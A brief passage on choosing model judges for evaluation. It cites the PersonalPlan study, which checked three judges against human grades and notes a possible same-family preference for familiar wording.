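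A smaller set of labels can still help in choosing judges. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which studies study plans for programming students, keeps its three final judges out of the training reward. It first compared the judges' verdicts with two graduate students' grades on 100 examples and required a minimum level of agreement. One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6, is from the same model family as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the plans in the dataset, so it could still prefer familiar wording. The human grades guard against this preference in a way that another model's vote can't.
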